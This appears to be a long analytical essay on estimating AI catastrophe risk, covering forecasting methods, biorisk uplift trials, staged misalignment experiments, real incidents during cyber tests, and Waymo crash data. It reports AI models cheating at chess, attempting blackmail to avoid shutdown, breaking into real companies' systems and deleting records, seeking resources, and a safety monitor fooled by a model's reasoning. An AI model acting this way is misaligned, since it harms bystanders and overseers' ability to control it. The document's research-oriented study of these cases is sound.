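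Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict what others may do. In their view, a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a political principle rather than a finding about forecasts. Someone who thinks companies must justify exposing everyone to a possible catastrophe would place the burden on the companies, and the unreliability of the same forecasts would then count against them.

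Forecasters also value numbers because they show how opinion is changing. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, when many commentators still doubted that it would. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but forecasters had earlier invasions to learn from and got an answer within weeks. If the estimated risk of extinction from AI rises, the change might reflect new evidence or simply a change of mood, and we won't see an outcome in time to tell which.

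Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as when AI will pass a particular test or how it will affect jobs. The tournament's forecasters did badly on this kind of question, but they learned of their errors within three years, and by 2026 the superforecasters had raised their expectations. The essay's advice to prefer superforecasters to experts has held up less well, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were further off on AI.

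### Separating doubt from ignorance

Lohn proposes that we keep asking for probabilities but stop relying on them alone. He uses two terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. In his example of a die with three hidden faces, the observer knows that one face has a star and two are blank, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. Two of the six faces are certainly blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap, 3/6, is the observer's ignorance.

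A single probability does not show how much ignorance lies behind it. Lohn calculates the probability of a catastrophe as C ÷ (C + N), where C is the evidence for it and N is the evidence against it. For the die, this is 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6), or 1/3. The table applies the formula to Lohn's two experts, who both say 25 per cent although one has a settled view and the other has almost no evidence.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
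|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Uncertain expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 25% |

Suppose both experts learn something that adds 0.001 to the case for catastrophe, taken from the case against in the first row and from ignorance in the second. The settled expert's probability rises to 25.1 per cent, while the uncertain expert's rises to 0.002 ÷ 0.005, or 40 per cent. A government that heard only "25 per cent" from each would not know that one answer was stable and the other could change sharply with a little new evidence.

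Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities can agree about the evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the concerned group who put it at 25 per cent could both have had a Belief of 0.0005. The sceptics would then have seen strong evidence against catastrophe (0.4995) and the concerned group almost none (0.0015). In that case, more arguments for catastrophe would not address their disagreement, and the two groups should discuss what evidence of safety would look like. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them for these figures.

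Combining experts is harder. Suppose that two experts say they are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, neither has given any evidence against it, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule gives:

(0.15 × 0.2) ÷ (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8) ≈ 4 per cent

The same two experts' answers can therefore produce a combined figure above both or far below both. These methods also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI researchers mostly read the same papers, so Lohn suggests a different method for them that works more like an average. He acknowledges that the available methods can give conflicting and sometimes paradoxical results.

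Belief and Plausibility are still guesses when experts supply them, and experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. But they make experts state how much they do not know, and a funder can then try to reduce that ignorance. Lohn gives the example of research in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time. Experts can now measure that behaviour in tests, but they still do not know when a model would begin to deceive people outside a laboratory or how society would respond.

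## What controlled experiments show about predicted AI harms

Researchers can test parts of the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe, even though they cannot stage one. They split the feared chain of events into steps and test those they can reproduce safely, usually the early ones.

Someone using AI to start an epidemic would have to plan the attack, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the pathogen before anyone intervened. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, were biological. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. This record may not predict future attacks well, because some attackers failed for lack of knowledge that AI might now supply. Researchers therefore measure "uplift", or how much better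 people perform with AI than with the internet alone.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a claim that AI increases biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They reviewed the research available in late 2024 and found it at an early stage and often speculative.

### From planning an attack to working in a laboratory

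Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested the planning step with AI models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could also use an AI model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, rather than the simple average of 5, because an attack needs both parts to work.

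Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. But with only 12 teams, the results were compatible with anything from AI lowering the average score by about 1.2 points to raising it by about 0.8. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested that model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

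Written tests soon gave more cause for concern. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. RAND itself published a much more pessimistic paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

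AI companies also ran their own trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2.53-fold uplift for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and a 1.7-fold uplift for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety rules to Opus 4.

AI can also help novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. The models often did better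 alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

The largest laboratory trial found much less uplift. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model making a virus, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

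AI may still have helped with individual steps. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In that group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices may have been unable to recognise wrong answers, and some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

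So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose that someone had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely. The trial had a 64 per cent chance of missing a doubling, and about a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing if there was nothing to find. Knowing only that the result was not statistically significant, the person should lower their credence in a doubling from 50 per cent to:

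(0.5 × 0.64) ÷ (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40 per cent

The trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, so the same calculation would lower a 50 per cent credence in a tripling to 22 per cent. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large uplift for novices in mid-2025 and weak evidence against a moderate one.

### What experts said a test result would mean

Experiments are more useful if people state in advance how each possible result would change their minds. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting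 test.

Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 had done it by April 2025. Under the averaging rule, an expert who held both median views could have given this result at most a 20 per cent chance. After learning the result, that expert should have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold, unless other evidence lowered it.

A later survey found no such rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity or virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The virology test result was already public, but the respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group and also counted outbreaks that did $1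 trillion of damage. But it suggests either that forecasters don't update as they say they will, or that passing the test seemed less important once a model had done it.

The same forecasters expected AI to help much more in the laboratory than it did. The table gives the share of novices they expected to complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
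| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small fall was reasonable because the results left a moderate uplift quite possible. The estimates also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the results may not fully explain the convergence.

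In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These experts therefore thought most of the added risk was avoidable.

### Harmful behaviour in staged settings

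For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, escape detection and gain enough power that people could not stop it. Experiments mostly test whether a model will take a harmful action when a scenario gives it an opportunity and some pressure to do so.

In one experiment, researchers told AI models to play chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat by rewriting the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. Models were more likely to cheat if the researchers told them that they could not win by playing normally.

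In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. In another version, Anthropic asked it to consider first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

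*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers thought apes were close to real language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated a request for an orange. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

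Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, has similar weaknesses. It often relies on striking anecdotes. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but fewer people know that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

The critics also say that many experiments have no comparison condition, or one that is too weak. In one well-known study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that models can underperform on request, but a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In other tests, models sometimes ignore an order to shut down while they are working on another task. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with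 a harmless case, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, its behaviour in the shutdown test may reflect contradictory instructions rather than resistance to being turned off.

Another objection is that the blackmail scenario blocked the model's other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material. Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as "pretending" or as "willing" to cause harm. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is weak evidence of how the actor behaves off stage.

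These are good reasons to distrust claims about motives, but weaker reasons to think the behaviour is harmless. A blackmail message could still do harm if the model that sent it was playing a role, and companies routinely assign roles to AI systems with access to real email. The difference between 55 and 6.5 per cent also suggests that a model may behave better in an obvious test than elsewhere. That comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic did not randomly assign whether the model concluded it was being tested, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

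A staged experiment can also be useful without estimating how common a behaviour is. In one test, a model traded on inside information and then lied about it, a result the researchers called an "existence proof". A single case can refute the claim that models never do such things. Cotra points to thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete tasks. In 2026, models broke into real companies' systems during tests that were meant to be simulated. Summerfield and colleagues themselves accept that o3 often cheated at chess, and they do not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

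Anthropic's experiment measured how often models attempt blackmail in a staged scenario, but not how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 10 million gives a model as strong a reason for blackmail as the scenario did. A model that attempts blackmail in 96 per cent of such cases, as in the experiment, would do so about once in 10 million tasks, or about 96 times a day at a billion tasks a day. If such situations were a thousand times rarer, there would be about one attempt every ten days.

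### Results that age within months

Participants in the laboratory trial of novices used models from mid-2025, and four new leading models came out during the trial. Organising it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. In METR's essay, a researcher who worked on the trial proposes running such a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. This would work best if companies could tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is much harder once anyone can download the model.

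METR's trials of AI coding tools show that a careful result can quickly become outdated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

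METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

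Suppose a programmer has two tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, the first takes nine hours and the second takes two, saving 45 per cent of the total time. If the programmer submits only the first task to the trial, the measured saving is 10 per cent.

METR (2026) reported that AI reduced working time by 18 per cent for programmers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because the tools had become too useful for people to give up, and thought the true saving was probably larger.

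Researchers can instead ask people how much AI helps them, as METR (2026) did in a survey of 349 technical workers that spring, but the first trial showed how wrong such answers can be. Researchers can also give everyone the same tasks, which prevents participants from holding tasks back but is less like their normal work.

Experiments can also compare one AI model with another. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked 20 novices to write plans for a biological task, ten using its Beam model and ten using a rival model, Kimi K3. Such a comparison can help show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from AI that people can already use, but not how much danger AI has added overall. Reflection described the results as not statistically significant, and its laboratory trials were still at an early stage in November 2026.

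### How much depends on the untested steps

Even if AI greatly improved novices' success in the laboratory, the risk of an epidemic might not rise by the same factor. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without. Given this fivefold difference, the median forecast for a major outbreak rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

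One way to interpret this is that only part of the risk depends on novices' laboratory skills. If that part is s, and it grows fivefold while the rest stays the same, then:

0.3% × (1 − s) + 0.3% × 5s = 0.7%

This gives s = 1/3. The other two-thirds would come from experts, accidents and anything else that novices' skills do not affect. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and the value is still based on their judgement rather than a measurement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also uses historical cases and expert opinion to calculate overall risk from test results.

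Some attackers might also take a route that nobody has tested. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the teams in RAND's exercise would have arrived at a deadlier weapon later, or found other ways of using AI to cause mass harm. The laboratory trial involved only novices, and studying teams of experts would be much harder, according to METR's essay. A reassuring result for one route should lower the risk estimate for that route more than for the others.

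The later steps in a misalignment catastrophe are even harder to test. Researchers can vary the instructions in a fictional company to find out what makes blackmail more likely, but they can't reproduce how real companies and governments would respond to a system that is trying to keep control. Predictions about whether people would stop it in time still rest mainly on argument.

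## What AI incidents and near misses show

Researchers create the conditions for harm in laboratory tests, but AI also causes harm in real-world use. For a few uses of AI, records of past harm are now good enough to estimate the risk as an insurer would.

### Self-driving taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table compares Waymo's published crash rates, which include crashes regardless of fault, with its estimates for human drivers in the same places.

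| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These rates imply that Waymo had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the result depends on whether the comparison is fair.

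Waymo has the two counts an insurer needs, crashes and miles travelled. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, including minor ones. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to estimate. Waymo starts from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Location matters a great deal, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) matched vehicle types, road types and locations in a similar way in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

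Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Other differences are harder to correct. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't establish whether Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. The cities get little snow, and the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. Waymo has a stake in the result, but it publishes the data so that other researchers can check the result.

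Parts of Waymo's record are still too short to show whether its cars are safer than human drivers. They have had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which Waymo reports as a 100 per cent reduction, but they have driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have none about 15 per cent of the time. Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so even Waymo's total mileage is too low to measure a modest improvement in the death rate.

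The cars' software and surroundings also keep changing. Waymo reported in a separate update that its results held steady as it added airport trips and more complex areas. It could check this because there have been enough injury crashes, roughly 180 so far, to track the injury rate. If a new software version doubled that rate, the extra crashes would soon show up in the data.

### Counting reports without counting use

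Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to a car's mileage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, lists harms ranging from wrongful arrests to deepfake fraud. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new incidents in the database in 2024, up from 149 in 2023.

The count of incidents rose by 56 per cent, but AI use was growing quickly too. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If all AI use had tripled over the same period, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. Nobody knows how much total use grew, so the count can't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous to use. It also depends on what journalists cover and how readily people recognise that AI was involved. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints has the same weakness.

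A database like this is still useful for showing that a kind of harm exists and how it comes about, but much less useful for showing that a harm does not exist, because people may not have looked for it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems. The search missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August, so a list of such incidents compiled in June would have omitted it.

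Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so the rate was about one in 69 million. The rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use, because the first includes a vast number of transcripts in which the model had no chance to attack anyone, and the second comes from a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards turned off.

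### What people predicted, and what happened in 2026

These breaches matter because people predicted something like them long before any AI system could carry one out. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, and "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". He reasoned that staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them even if nobody asked it to.

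*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, described more ordinary accidents, such as a cleaning robot "knocking over a vase because it can clean faster by doing so". The paper also warned that systems might exploit loopholes in how developers reward them, or behave badly in settings unlike their training environments.

All four incidents that Anthropic found began as security exercises. An outside partner had built simulated networks, and each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

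Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased Anthropic research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to end its task.

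Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. It disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved in misaligned ways, by interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and by pursuing the task recklessly.

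Researchers gathered some of the evidence for this by replaying the incidents with changes. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

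Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes clear that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the British case. A faulty set-up therefore cannot explain why the model went beyond the limits of the test.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, which led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

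The table compares the predictions with this record.

| Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems break into other machines (2008) | Models from four developers did so during tests |
| They acquire resources (2008) | In one case, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed to finish its task |
| They harm bystanders while pursuing a task (2016) | Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records |
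| They resist being turned off (2008) | Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents |
| They copy themselves to other machines (2008) | Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of the model |
| People permanently lose control of them | Nobody has observed this |

The first row supports Omohundro's argument less than it seems to. He expected a chess-playing system to break into computers because doing so would help it win. Anthropic's models were already taking part in a hacking exercise, and they attacked the wrong targets. That is closer to the vase broken by accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) than to Omohundro's power-seeking robot (2008). The search for cryptocurrency fits his argument better, since nobody had asked the model to find money.

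Neither paper gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score the predictions as forecasts. As with Arrhenius, we can't tell from a striking success how many similar warnings have failed. But the breaches do show that AI systems can act this way outside a simulation.

How much they should change someone's view of catastrophic risk depends on what that person expected. Suppose somebody had a 10 per cent credence that AI would cause a catastrophe, and thought breaches like these were 90 per cent likely by now if it would and 60 per cent likely if it would not. Their credence should rise to:

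(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 per cent

By the same formula, someone who had thought such breaches only 10 per cent likely in a world not heading for catastrophe should raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 50 per cent. They might instead decide that they had underestimated how likely such breaches are in a safe world, but they would need a better reason than wanting to keep their old estimate.

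### What investigators did not find

Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had hidden their actions, worked with other AI agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it also gave METR wide access to investigate independently. Simulations of the incidents suggest that its newer models behave better, but these tests have the weaknesses of any staged setting.

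The OpenAI episode seems to have been more worrying in one respect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking one year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe large groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. They chose the episode to show how well the book had aged. Even on their account, successive groups of agents ended and new ones started over the summer, and no group gained lasting control of anything that people could not take back.

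Breaches like these test only some of the steps towards a catastrophe. The models were able to enter real systems and tended to do so under some conditions, and people had given them the opportunity, by mistake or on purpose. The breaches did not show that models could survive a determined effort to stop them, or that companies and governments would fail to make that effort.

Anthropic's checks of its own safeguards give some evidence about that later step. The filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But a monitor meant to catch dangerous behaviour afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning presented the setting as a simulation. When researchers hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50 per cent. A safeguard can therefore fail for the same reason as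 the model it monitors, so a developer that multiplied their separate failure rates would underestimate the chance of both failing.

### How little a clean record can prove

It is tempting to find reassurance in the years that have passed without a catastrophe. Suppose that AI had the same probability, p, of causing a catastrophe each year, and that each year was independent of the others. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be (1 − p)^10. With the same 5 per cent cut-off as for the million car-years without a crash, the highest value of p that the record allows is:

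p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 per cent

After ten years without an event, an annual risk of about one in four still cannot be ruled out at 95 per cent confidence. Longer records without an event can rule out smaller risks, but only slowly.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The 26 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. Few people who worry about AI think there has been an annual risk near that high, so a clean decade does little to settle their dispute with the sceptics. The chance of a clean decade would be 90 per cent at an annual risk of 1 per cent, and 99.9 per cent at an annual risk of 0.01 per cent. Seeing one should therefore multiply the odds people give the lower figure over the higher one by only about 1.1.

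Even this assumes that the risk stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. If systems changed so much each year that earlier ones were no guide to new ones, only the first row of the table would apply, and a year without a catastrophe would rule out only risks above 95 per cent. Older systems are probably some guide to newer ones, but no one knows how good a guide.

A risk can grow for years without causing a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 0.01 per cent in the first year and doubles every year. The first ten years would have a 90 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe, yet the risk in the eleventh year would be about 10 per cent. Waymo would notice a problem like this early, because it would see more minor crashes before it saw many deaths. For AI in general, the nearest equivalent would be a careful count of near misses.

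Near misses would help most if people knew how often they turn into disasters. Multiplying the number of breaches per year by the chance that each one ends in catastrophe would give an annual risk. But ten breaches without a catastrophe would rule out only a chance above 26 per cent per breach. The true figure for the 2026 breaches was surely far lower, but people are confident of this mainly because they doubt that the models were capable of much worse, not because the record shows it.

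### An outside review of one company's case

METR used similar reasoning when it examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The last claim rests partly on the company's experience with earlier models, which is evidence only to the extent that the new models resemble them. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

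Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

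Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their agreement is therefore not strong independent evidence that the models were safe, but their doubts are harder to dismiss because Anthropic had a strong incentive to present its best evidence.

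Reassurance based on models' limited ability also weakens as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI speeding up its own development, drawing on much more internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

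Methods for assessing later models are still unsettled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that a model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more powerful. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it. Waymo already lets them do this for car crashes, but an AI developer would also have to publish evidence about how its models behave when no accident has occurred.

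## How the public weighs observed and projected harms

Most people learn about AI catastrophe from news stories and about AI itself from everyday use. Psychologists have found that these two ways of learning can push people's judgement of a danger in opposite directions.

### Dread, description and experience

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) maps 81 hazards using people's ratings of features such as whether those exposed can control the danger. The ratings varied mainly along two scales. Nuclear reactor accidents rated high on "dread", which combined a lack of control with catastrophic consequences. DNA technology rated high on "unknown", which combined newness with harm that is hard to detect.

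Dread seems to matter more than novelty in what people fear. In an earlier study of 30 hazards, three things together predicted almost perfectly how students and members of the League of Women Voters judged overall risk: how much dread a hazard caused, how likely an accident was to kill, and how many deaths people expected. Experts' judgements did not track any of the study's nine features. AI takeover, as people usually describe it, would score high on both of Slovic's scales, so his work predicts that it should frighten the public.

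In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how people treat rare outcomes. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, clicked them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, and then chose one for a real payout of 2 cents a point. The table shows four of the six problems. In each group, 25 students answered each problem.

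| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

Students who read the odds acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled acted as if rare outcomes were less likely. In the last row, which shows the choice closest to a disaster, 36 per cent of those who read the odds risked the large loss, compared with 72 per cent of those who sampled.

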